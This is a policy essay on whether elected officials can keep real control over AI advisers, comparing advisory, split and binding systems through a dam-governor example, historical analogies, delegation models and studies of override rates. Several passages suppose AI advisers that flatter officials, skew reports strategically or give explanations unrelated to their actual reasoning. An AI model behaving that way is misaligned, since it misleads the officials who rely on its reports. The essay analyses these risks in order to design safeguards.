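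A council may be more vulnerable to agenda control than a single governor. Cameron and McCarty report that an agenda setter gains nothing by making new proposals after each refusal when facing one official who knows what to expect. But in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that a setter who can make successive proposals to a voting body gets its favourite outcome from any starting point, even when the members look ahead. Their result requires a condition on preferences that holds in many choices with several dimensions, including how to divide money. A cabinet voting on a series of budget proposals from one adviser could meet these conditions.

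Some of the adviser's influence comes before the official has any options to consider. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that automated systems turn need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability, which affects which options later look realistic. Ji writes mainly about the people subject to such decisions, but the point applies to officials too. An optimiser that counts only property losses will recommend flooding the 1,000 cheap houses, and the governor may never see the plan that floods 200 expensive ones.

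### The Chancellor Trap

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds similar problems in imperial China. Emperors had the right to decide, but could not observe a vast territory or read all the paperwork it produced, so power went to the people who handled the documents. Niu argues that AI systems can now occupy the chancellor's position, and takes one mechanism from each of three dynasties.

In the Qin example, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept silent, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted, and the court became too frightened to contradict him. Niu compares this with training language models on human ratings. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the model learns to agree with users even when they are wrong. A governor who asks why a low release is safe may then receive a persuasive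 case for it.

The comparison is imperfect, because Zhao Gao made the court repeat his own falsehood, whereas a flattering model repeats the governor's. The governor would be badly informed, but control would not have shifted to the model. Niu proposes pairing each recommendation with a mandatory critique and recording how officials resolved the disagreement.

Under the Tang, the order in which documents reached the emperor could shape his decisions. After the An Lushan Rebellion, emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to put some reports ahead of others. If news of a famine reached the emperor after he had approved a campaign, it could not affect that decision. The modern counterpart is software that ranks the documents in a collection by their mathematical similarity to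 a question and passes only the top few to a language model.

I think this is the most serious of Niu's comparisons for an elected official, because the official cannot solve it by reading carefully. An old inspection report might explain the strange water pressure in May, but if the search ranks it too low, the governor will see a clear, well-sourced briefing without it. Niu proposes that systems record which documents they retrieved and then excluded, and why. Auditors could then check whether a particular kind of evidence is repeatedly excluded.

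The Ming dynasty's Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister in 1380 to concentrate executive power in himself, which left the throne with more paperwork than one person could manage. Secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could approve the draft in red ink or write a different answer, but according to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever they proposed. Approving a draft was much less work than rejecting it, because rejection required him to work out a new answer himself.

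Language models create the same imbalance by making fluent drafts almost effortless to produce. Niu cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer took the punishment, much as a governor would for signing a bad draft. For high-stakes decisions, Niu wants compulsory delays and a rule that officials inspect the evidence or write down their reasons before approving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring officials to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and then to explain why they agree or disagree with it.

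These safeguards require time the governor lacks. Applying them to 1,000 recommendations at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The governor could apply them only to the most important decisions, but would then need a way to identify those decisions.

### Quiet records and hidden failures

Niu also argues that a capable digital bureaucracy can absorb its mistakes before the public hears of them. Niu tests this with data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The main outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures and controversies, lists at least one incident for a country in a given year. The main explanatory measure is the country's score in the previous year on the UN's Online Service Index, which measures how extensive and sophisticated a government's digital services are. The analysis follows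 changes within each country and allows for a steady trend over time.

| Outcome | Explanatory measure | Estimate (standard error) | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 |
| Incident rate per million people | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 |
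| Concentration of AI workers | Education and skills | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 |

The index runs from 0 to 1, and in the linear estimate a rise of 0.1 goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. That estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The logit estimate is significant at the 5% level, but the logit model excludes four countries where the outcome never changed. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the panel's 80 country-years also contain less independent information than 80 separate measurements would.

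Niu finds no clear link between online services and the incident rate, and takes this to suggest that digitisation affects whether failures become visible more than how many there are. Niu describes the rate estimate as conditional on an incident being recorded. However, the regression uses the same 80 country-years as the linear model of whether any incident was recorded, so it appears to include years with none. The estimate is therefore hard to use as evidence for Niu's interpretation.

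Niu acknowledges that fewer recorded failures might mean fewer failures. Suppose a government has 20 failures a year and half become public, so ten are recorded. If better administration halves the failures, the record falls to five. If there are still 20 failures but only a quarter become public, the record also falls to five, so the database can't distinguish between the two cases.

Niu answers with two scandals in countries that score highly for digital government. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients, who found them very hard to challenge. In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm, whose inputs included dual nationality, to select childcare benefit claims for fraud enforcement. Case officers could in theory review the files, but Niu reports that the algorithm's label was practically impossible to overcome. In both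 countries, serious harm built up while little of it appeared in the public record.

The scandals prove that a record with few reported problems can hide great harm, but not how often this happens, because we know only about those that became public. Random audits would be more informative than the scandals or the database, because auditors would examine decisions that nobody had complained about. The panel is a weak test of whether failures stay hidden, partly because the database covers private companies' products as well as government systems. It does not test whether officials have lost control, because it does not measure how politicians treat advice.

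### Institutions that can say no

In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on friction, which requiring a human signature does not protect. Civil servants object to instructions, judges block orders, and administrators demand reasons or work slowly on policies they oppose. "A legion of isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" would keep people formally in charge while removing all of that resistance.

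Livermore uses "algocracy" more narrowly than Danaher does, for government in which algorithms support human institutions whose members can still argue and refuse. When that resistance is gone, Livermore calls the result an "algoarchy", in which authority passes smoothly from a few people at the top to the public.

The governor may also have too much power in an algoarchy, which is a separate worry from losing power to the adviser. Suppose the governor wants to keep the reservoir high before an election to please farmers, and changes the program's objective to do so. A dam engineer might protest, leak the instruction or refuse to move the gates, but a program will recalculate the release as instructed. Requiring the governor's signature doesn't reduce this danger, and a government that replaced its engineers with such a program would increase it.

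Friction has drawbacks, because lazy, prejudiced or corrupt officials can also use the freedom to resist. Livermore accepts that Albania, which has a recognised corruption problem in public purchasing, may have good reason to rely more on algorithms there. But he says some discretion in awarding contracts helps new communities gain a place in politics, and an algorithm may not be able to distinguish this from an official rewarding a relative. People may struggle to do so as well. His argument is most persuasive for decisions where the state can use force against people or where a mistake would be hard to reverse, and it gives little reason to preserve slow arguments over a routine March release.

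### What defenders can reply

Ministers have long signed drafts written by other people. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive's decisions, and Ming emperors were approving prepared answers centuries before computers. If relying on drafts made authority empty, elected officials would already have lost theirs. The fair comparison is between a governor with a computer adviser and a governor with human advisers, who also filter information and have their own interests.

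An important advantage of human advisers is that they disagree with each other. A finance department and an agriculture department will usually send the governor different accounts of the same proposal. If both use the same system, they may share its blind spots. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) discusses this risk as "algorithmic monoculture", but also points out that people do not rely on machines automatically and sometimes reject them after seeing errors. A computer adviser can also keep a complete log of what it left out.

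Defenders can add that overrides may be rare because the advice is good. Suppose a governor rejects ten of 1,000 recommendations. The governor is an excellent check if only those ten were bad, but almost useless if 200 were. Counting overrides therefore cannot show whether the official's final say is a formality.

A veto can have an effect even when it is never used. In the flood-defence example, the adviser wants €100 million but proposes €70 million because the governor would reject anything higher. The governor never refuses a proposal, yet the power to refuse has saved €30 million. For this reason, Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can infer nothing about a veto's power from how often it is used. Aghion and Tirole similarly warn that anyone who counts how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for the proposals that subordinates never bothered to make.

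This reply works well for human advisers and for systems that adapt to what officials will accept. But an optimiser with a fixed objective does not withhold recommendations because they might be refused. If its recommendations are almost never overruled, either the governor agrees with them or nobody is reading them. Auditors could find out which by re-examining a sample of approvals or by inserting a few recommendations they know to be bad.

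*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive when the person approving can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. This standard does not depend on counting overrides. A minister with a competent department can often do all of this. A governor with a computer adviser can too, provided the region still employs people who could carry out the checks.

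### When an advisory system becomes a split system

The defenders' reply covers only recommendations that somebody considers. The algorithm decides the 950 a year that the governor signs without looking, so the arrangement already works as a split system.

It may be a bad split system, because nobody designed the rule that separates the 50 cases the governor reads from the other 950. Suppose ten of the 1,000 cases are edge cases. If the governor reads 50 at random, they will include an average of 0.5 edge cases. A referral rule that catches 80% of edge cases would send the governor eight. An experienced aide who skims the pile might do better than chance, but nobody would have tested the aide as engineers would test a referral rule, so the region would have no estimate of how much better.

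Random checks are still useful, because the governor can't learn from a referral rule about errors in the cases it treats as routine. If 10% of the routine recommendations are bad, a careful check of 20 chosen at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one. The governor could therefore read 30 referred cases and 20 random routine ones. The governor would still leave most routine decisions to the system, but deliberately and with some evidence about whether that is wise.

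Aghion and Tirole describe a comparable strategy in human organisations, where a superior with many subordinates may build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since the superior could overrule the smaller decisions but chooses not to.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of every action as impossible for AI agents that carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people instead make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is, and review other actions in batches. Developers can relax the approval requirements as an agent demonstrates that it is reliable. Relaxing them for the dam needs care, because hundreds of sound releases on ordinary mornings are little evidence of how the system will handle the sensor pattern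 in May.

An unread advisory system still differs from an openly split one in two ways. The governor can start reading the routine recommendations again at any time without a change in the law, though years of good advice may make that less likely. By signing, the governor also becomes responsible for all 1,000 decisions. Niu borrows the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they barely control. The term fits a governor who had no realistic chance to check the decisions, but it fits less well if the governor could have asked for a tested referral rule and preferred to tell voters that a human approved everything.

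## The case for letting the algorithm's decision bind

Critics of the advisory arrangement say that a governor who signs 950 recommendations a year without reading them has lost control. Supporters of binding systems argue that the signing is wasted effort. A signature that changes nothing only delays the decision, and an official who does step in may replace a good water release with a worse one. These supporters want politicians to say what they want from the dam and let the system run it.

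### Politicians choose the goals, AI chooses the policies

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, builds the argument from three premises:

1. The first purpose of politics is to find a society's fundamental values, and people should judge policies by those values.
2. Governments should carry out the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.

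If all three are true, it seems that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. The third premise is an assumption about future systems, and Sætra grants that his argument doesn't hold until it comes true. To set aside technical doubts, he imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box". People feed it goals and constraints, and in rigorous tests it beats human experts at reaching the goals. He asks whether the society should use the box, given that nobody can work out how it does this.

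Sætra considers five objections, two of which concern participation. Some readers of Aristotle hold that people need political activity to flourish, and many theorists think a government is legitimate only if citizens take part in it. Sætra replies that few citizens help make policy now, and that citizens would still debate values, which may be easier to join in than a debate about the tax code. He points to WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. The service became more efficient, and people thought it fairer.

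Another objection is that computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Taken literally, that would ban brake assistance in cars, so Sætra thinks the real concern is who answers for the decision. He suggests making the system's producers legally responsible or having a human council supervise it, and he gives the same reply to the objection about accountability. He answers the objection about opacity by saying that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that they can judge a tax system by its results.

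The reply about opacity is much more convincing for taxes than for dam evacuations. A government can watch the effects of a new tax for two years and correct it, whereas the first bad result of an evacuation policy may be thousands of deaths. It would also be hard to find council members who can scrutinise such algorithms, since Sætra concedes that few people can.

He concludes that none of the objections is decisive if people control society's goals and the government keeps backup and control mechanisms. He also wants people to be able to intervene in crises, because machine-learning systems handle sudden change badly. Covid-19 disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour. Even this defence of rule by AI therefore includes a role for people in edge cases, and it differs from the advisory arrangement mainly over whether the algorithm's decisions should bind in ordinary times. Sætra later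 sounded more cautious about technocracy in general, saying in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* that "we should be wary of trying to go all out".

### When delegating beats taking advice

Economists have a separate argument for delegation, which applies even if the adviser's aims differ slightly from the official's. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a better-informed adviser with different aims will share what it knows only as a rough range. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the official does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of aims is small compared with the official's uncertainty.

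Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through a simple version. To apply it to the dam, let *x* be the release the governor would choose with full information, in units of 100 cubic metres a second. Every value of *x* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and only the system can calculate it. The system is designed to aim for a release of *x* + *b*, perhaps because its supplier worries more about floods than droughts. The governor's loss is the square of the distance between the actual release and *x*.

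If the governor delegates, the release is always *x* + *b* and the loss is always *b*². With *b* at 0.1, that is 0.01.

If the system only advises, the governor can't correct its bias by subtracting 0.1 from each report, because a strategic system would expect this and add another 0.1. The governor would then subtract more, and the exact number would stop being informative. The system can credibly send only a rough message. With *b* at 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and the governor responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. When *x* is exactly 0.3, the system's preferred decision is 0.4, which is 0.25 from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by switching messages. The governor's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, about three times the loss from delegating.

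In general, each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so fewer ranges fit as *b* grows. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no useful advice is possible, so the governor releases 0.5 every time and loses 1/12, about 0.083.

| Bias *b* | Delegate fully | Take advice and decide | Delegate with a ceiling of 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
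| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

At 0.3, a governor who must either delegate fully or keep control should keep control. The last column adds a third choice, letting the system decide but forbidding releases above a ceiling. That choice does at least as well as the other two in every row.

Ottaviani also considers an adviser that cannot tell whether the official will read its advice critically or follow it blindly. If the two are equally likely and *b* is 0.1, in one equilibrium the system overstates the release by 0.2. A critical governor corrects for this and loses nothing, but one who signs blindly loses 0.04, four times the loss from delegating openly. An official who does not intend to read the recommendations may therefore be better off with a binding system.

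### What the model leaves out

The argument against advice depends on an adviser that adapts its reports to the governor's reactions and whose reasoning nobody can inspect. An optimiser with a fixed, published objective does not add another 0.1 when the governor starts subtracting, so the governor can recover *x* exactly, and advice then works better than delegation. A language model trained on which recommendations officials accept is closer to Crawford and Sobel's adviser, so the case for delegating to it is stronger, provided its bias is small.

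But the governor may not know the bias. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *b* is 0.1 and a 10% chance that a badly written objective has made it 0.9. The expected loss from delegating is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is higher than the expected loss from ignoring the system.

Squared error is also a poor measure of catastrophe, though it isn't obvious whether a better measure would favour delegation or the advisory arrangement. In the example of the dam releases with *b* at 0.1, if any error above 0.2 bursts the dam, it never bursts under delegation, where the error is always 0.1, but it bursts 30% of the time under the advisory arrangement. If releasing even 0.05 too much floods the town, however, the town floods every time under delegation and 40% of the time under the advisory arrangement. Both calculations assume that the system has perfect information about *x*, which is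 the assumption most likely to fail in an edge case.

Changes to the organisation can also reverse Dessein's result. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* places a senior official between a minister and the informed expert, and finds that advice sometimes beats delegation because the official's filtering makes the expert more forthcoming. *Informational control and organizational design* finds a similar reversal when the person in charge can limit how precise the expert's information is.

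People also give more honest advice than the theory predicts. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had participants act as managers and better-informed workers who had to choose one of three projects. Both preferred the same project in three of the four possible situations and opposite projects in the fourth. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. Managers often kept the decision for themselves and relied on the workers' advice. Some of this honesty may come from a human dislike of lying, and that part is weak evidence about software.

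### Rules made on a calm day

A binding system can help even if the algorithm's judgment is no better than the politician's. Suppose the governor spends a week with the engineers in July and decides that the town must evacuate whenever the estimated chance of dam failure passes 10%. On the November night the estimate reaches 12%. A false alarm would be expensive, an election is four months away, and new readings will arrive within the hour. The governor keeps waiting for the next readings, whereas under a binding rule the evacuation order would have gone out at once.

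This is the argument for pre-commitment, in which people restrict their later choices because they expect to choose badly under pressure. It fits electoral accountability better than the magical decision box does, because an elected official wrote the rule and can defend it to voters. The rule is also easy to understand, although the 12% estimate may not be.

In a recession, people cut their spending, so other people lose their jobs, and governments sometimes send out money to counter this. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, a chapter in a 2019 Brookings book on recessions, Sahm, then a Federal Reserve economist, proposed that these payments start without a new decision by Congress. They would begin when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least 0.50 percentage points above its low of the previous 12 months. If the low was 4.0%, the trigger would be 4.5%.

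The first year's payments would total 0.7% of GDP. Every adult would get the same amount, plus half that amount for each dependent child. If unemployment rose by 2 points or more, a second round with the same total would follow. After unemployment peaked, the payments would shrink. If the rate started at 5%, peaked at 10% and then fell to 9%, that year's total would be (9 − 5 − 2)/(10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds, of the first year's.

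Sahm tested the trigger on the unemployment figures that officials had at the time. From 1970 to 2018, unemployment rose enough to set it off only during recessions or shortly after them. In the last six recessions of that period, the trigger would have started payments within three months on average. Congress started relief later than the trigger would have and ended it sooner. It had to pass three laws to keep one payroll tax cut going through 2011 and 2012, then let it expire while unemployment was still 2.7 points above its level before the recession.

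The evidence that payments work comes from 2001 and 2008, when the US government could not pay everyone at once and used the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers to decide who was paid when. Economists could then compare people who had the money with similar people who were still waiting. In the three months after payment, households spent 20 to 40% of the 2001 rebate on nondurable goods such as food. For 2008, the estimate is 50 to 90% of the payment, including spending on cars and other durable goods. But in surveys, only about 20% of adults said they had mostly spent the money.

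This is good evidence for sending people money in a recession, but weaker evidence for making the decision automatic, because Congress had chosen to make all the payments that economists studied. Sahm also set the 0.50 threshold knowing the dates of past recessions, so some of its accuracy may be hindsight. And the trigger does not distinguish mild recessions from severe ones. Unemployment rose by similar amounts early in the 2001 and 2008 recessions, but its eventual rise was more than twice as large in the later one.

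She also describes an advisory version, in which Congress sets the amounts in advance but votes on whether to pay when the trigger is met. Having the preparation already done would save much of the time, but Congress could still be too afraid to approve the payments.

Fortune (2020) reported that during the pandemic slump Sahm again urged Congress to adopt automatic triggers, this time giving a fixed unemployment rate of 8% as an example. Her earlier trigger detects the start of a recession, and in 2020 everybody already knew one had started. The change was sensible, but it meant that the rule's own designer wanted a different rule once an unusual crisis arrived.

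### An algorithm instead of the other party

Distrust between parties may make binding algorithms more attractive. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 on whether they would support AI setting the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. The experimenters could truthfully link the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, to either party, because Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed him as chair and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him.

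People supported AI more when they learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell than when they learned that their own party's president had. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that seeing him as the other side's appointee raised support by over 45% among people whose view of him changed because of this information. The average effect across all participants would be smaller, because many did not change their view of him.

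A binding algorithm could then serve as a truce between parties. Suppose each party values governing at 10, an algorithm at 6 and government by its opponents at 0. Before an election with even odds, both prefer the algorithm, because a half chance of governing is worth only 5. After the election, the winner would rather switch it off, so the parties would have to commit to it beforehand, as with the evacuation rule.

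Partisan feeling isn't always this predictable. In *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, Binder, Couture and Smit (2025) found that the president's party always trusted the Fed most from 2001 to 2023, but that after a Republican took office in 2025, Republicans still trusted it less than Democrats did. Interest rates are also unusual, since legislatures already leave them to unelected central bankers. There is clear resistance to delegating broader powers. In a poll of young American voters reported by The Washington Times in December 2025, at least six in ten opposed leaving policy, military and human rights decisions to an advanced AI.

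### Tests from administrative law

Legislatures have long given binding powers to agencies with more expertise than their own. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on the American law that controls those agencies to consider when AI systems should help govern AI. He calls the analysis preliminary, but several of its lessons can serve as tests for other decisions.

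- **A limited purpose.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit if it wants to hand over a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that critical risk thresholds and military uses of autonomous AI may need human design or close human oversight.
- **Real reasons.** Courts check that an agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, even when judges cannot tell whether the decision was correct.
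- **Public participation.** An agency making a rule has to notify the people affected and consider their comments. They may know something it does not.
- **Outside control of the limits.** In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them power. By analogy, an AI system should not decide how far its own authority extends.

The March release can pass all four tests. The governor sets *w* after hearing from farmers and townspeople, the system keeps its data and calculations, and somebody else decides which releases count as routine. Choosing which district to flood fails the first test unless the governor has explicitly given the system a value for a displaced household. The evacuation might or might not pass. Lives depend on it, but Caputo would consider letting an AI propose a risk threshold for an accountable person to accept or reject, and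 the governor could make that decision in July.

The test of real reasons may be the hardest for language models to pass. Lawyers can question the officials who made a decision and read their memos, but a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. But Caputo thinks we could eventually learn more about a model by examining its internal workings and written reasoning than courts can learn about human agencies.

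### Bad objectives, lock-in and who writes the rule

A binding system with a bad objective will pursue it until somebody intervenes. The property-loss optimiser would flood the 1,000 cheap homes before the governor could choose the other plan. Sætra acknowledges that systems reflect their creators' values and that many creators want profit, and he proposes supervision as the remedy. That may be enough for routine releases, where people can spot a bad *w* from a few dry fields before it does much harm, but it is a weak remedy when the first visible mistake is the catastrophe.

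Lock-in is a harder problem because pre-commitment requires some of it. If the governor can cancel the evacuation rule in a minute, the governor will cancel it on the November night, but a rule that nobody can cancel will keep using the 10% threshold after engineers have rebuilt the dam. One solution would be to let the governor change the threshold at any time, with the change taking effect 60 days later. The threshold could then be updated for the rebuilt dam, while a change made out of fear that night would take effect too late to alter the evacuation decision.

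The rule will also bind people who did not write it. A new governor may win office by promising farmers more water, then find that the previous governor's *w* still controls the gates. Even a rule that looks technical contains political choices, such as Sahm's decision to pay rich and poor adults the same amount. Voters cannot remove a supplier that makes those choices, and a governing party that makes them can favour its own supporters long after it loses power. Rules could expire a few months after each election unless the new government renews them, but the truce between parties would then end with them.

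### Binding routine decisions with a power to suspend

A compromise is to make the system's decisions binding in routine cases and give elected officials the power to suspend it. At the dam, the governor would set *w* and a permitted range of releases each season, and the system would move the gates within that range without a signature. The governor or the regional assembly could suspend the system at any time. During a suspension, the gates would follow a cautious schedule that engineers had already prepared.

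Ottaviani's ceiling supports the permitted range, although choosing the best ceiling requires knowing the system's bias. The power to suspend has less support from theory. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) presents a model in which delegation does not have this advantage. An optimiser with a fixed objective would not adjust its proposals to avoid a veto, as a strategic adviser can in the flood-defence example.

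Suspension could also undo the pre-commitment, because a frightened governor could suspend the evacuation rule at 12%. The region could prevent this by letting the governor order an evacuation alone at any estimate, but requiring the dam safety director's agreement to stop one that the rule had ordered. The May readings are harder to deal with, because nobody would suspend the system over a release within the permitted range unless they had noticed something wrong.

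## How often officials follow or overrule recommendations, and with what results

Advisory, split and binding systems all depend at some point on a person noticing and stopping a bad recommendation. Research on working officials gives some idea of whether they behave more like the careful official, who stops 80% of bad recommendations, or the careless one, who stops 10%. Almost none of this research covers officials comparable to a governor.

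Comparing officials who have the algorithm's advice with officials who don't shows whether the advice improves decisions. To find out whether the official adds anything, researchers have to compare advised officials with the algorithm alone. The two comparisons are easy to confuse, and an algorithm's accuracy doesn't settle the result of either. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that even a highly accurate recommendation may have little effect if judges routinely disregard it.

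### What is known about elected officials

In a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). These figures don't show what they do when the AI disagrees with them.

Experiments on politicians have mostly used evidence from human researchers. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented established expert findings on three policy debates to local and state policymakers in the United States. Republicans were more likely to welcome the findings in some debates and Democrats in others, but the policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side.

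Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors, council members and school board officials. Each saw evidence on two of four policies, such as rent control and cash assistance. The evidence was either strong (several studies with large samples) or weak (a single small study or an anecdotal report). Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. Conservatives found even strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive, but ideology made little difference on two of the other policies. The researchers drew their contacts from a database of more than 15,000 officials, so those who answered may be unusually interested in research.

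Neither experiment tested algorithmic advice, which recommends a specific action, such as that the governor release 80 cubic metres a second today. A research finding describes what usually happens and leaves the politician to decide how to respond. The local officials showed good sense largely by treating strong and weak evidence differently, but an algorithm's recommendation comes without a label showing which kind supports it.

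More recent studies come closer to filling this gap but don't fill it. *What policymakers want* (2026) surveyed 1,713 American local policymakers in November 2025 about how they weigh evidence when recommending whether to expand a policy, but the evidence was again ordinary policy research. Burlacu's *GenAI* reports an experiment that did involve AI, in which 813 Italian policymakers had to imagine preparing a policy proposal and commissioning a summary of the scientific evidence. According to the registered design (Bazzoli, *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, 2025), each chose eight times between two summaries that differed in cost, delivery time and who produced them. A summary by AI alone could arrive in a day and cost as little as €250, while one by experts took at least two weeks and cost at least €1,000.

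The Italians strongly disliked summaries by AI alone, even when these were cheaper and faster. At a given cost and delivery time, they preferred AI with expert review to either AI or experts alone. They objected less to AI when told that it had been validated for the task. The experiment was designed to compare people in political roles with administrators, and Burlacu found that the effects did not vary with institutional role. This is slight evidence that politicians and civil servants have similar attitudes to AI. But the experiment measured which summary participants would order, and a governor who would never have ordered an AI's opinion may still follow one that is already available when a decision is urgent.

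Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which elected officials accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation on a public decision. The evidence we have is about civil servants, judges, caseworkers and members of the public.

### Civil servants and automation bias

Psychologists first found automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, in fields such as aviation and healthcare. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it in government. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. If automation bias were present, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

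Automation bias did not appear in any of the three experiments. The first two, with 605 and 904 participants, put ordinary citizens in a role that citizens can hold. The third tested 1,345 civil servants.

This result compares deference to algorithms with deference to human experts, and both could be high. Suppose 60% of civil servants follow the algorithm against the evidence and 60% follow the expert. The experiment would correctly show no special deference to machines, even though most participants had accepted advice they had reason to doubt. By this measure, a governor who would sign any draft, whether from an aide or a computer, has no automation bias. Survey participants also consider only one case and know they are being studied, conditions very different from those of an official who has already signed hundreds of decisions that year.

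Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, and the source of the advice made no significant difference. The civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert. The result may also reflect a difference between civil servants and the public, because the third experiment changed both the timing and the kind of participant.

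Selective adherence could be the greater danger for a politician. A governor who follows the model's advice only when it favours loyal districts would often override it and so look independent.

### Judges and caseworkers with real cases

Most of the evidence from real decisions comes from American courts, where software estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest. Researchers can check the predictions against these outcomes. The tools are mostly simple scoring systems built with older statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise the first randomised field trial of such a tool and a study of sentencing in Virginia. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Outside the courts, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied workers who screen calls to a child-maltreatment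 hotline.

| Who decided | What the tool offered | How often they followed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges in the randomised trial | Advice on bail, from a nine-factor score | 70% of the time | Error rates much like those of judges who did not see the tool |
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | Advice to release, release with check-ins, or detain | Frequent overrides, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants | Misconduct 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm alone |
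| Sentencing judges in Virginia | Advice to divert low-risk offenders from prison | Frequent overrides | In a simulation, following the advice meant less prison and slightly more reoffending |
| Hotline workers | A risk score for each case | More agreement after the tool arrived | Less agreement when a glitch made the displayed score wrong |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges in the court studies relied too heavily on the recommendations, and in Virginia the tool's influence fell over time. This counts against the critics' prediction that human approval always becomes a formality. But judges are used to defending their discretion, and they decide one person's case at a time. The prediction is much more plausible for a governor with 1,000 recommendations and little time to review them.

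The court studies also show that advice can have little effect. In the randomised trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the tool's advice made about as many errors of each kind as judges who did not. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than the algorithm.

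A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies looks more encouraging. It gives an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which would lower a 30% rate to about 21%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers rated the evidence as weak.

### Which overrides help

The mid-Atlantic study is the most direct test of whether human judgment improves on the algorithm, because it compares judges who see the algorithm's recommendations with the algorithm alone. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss a court date or are arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate how many would have done so if the court had instead released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If the estimate is 14, the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking made the decisions worse. The number of releases has to be the same in both cases, because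 otherwise a strict judge would look more accurate than a lenient one just by detaining more people.

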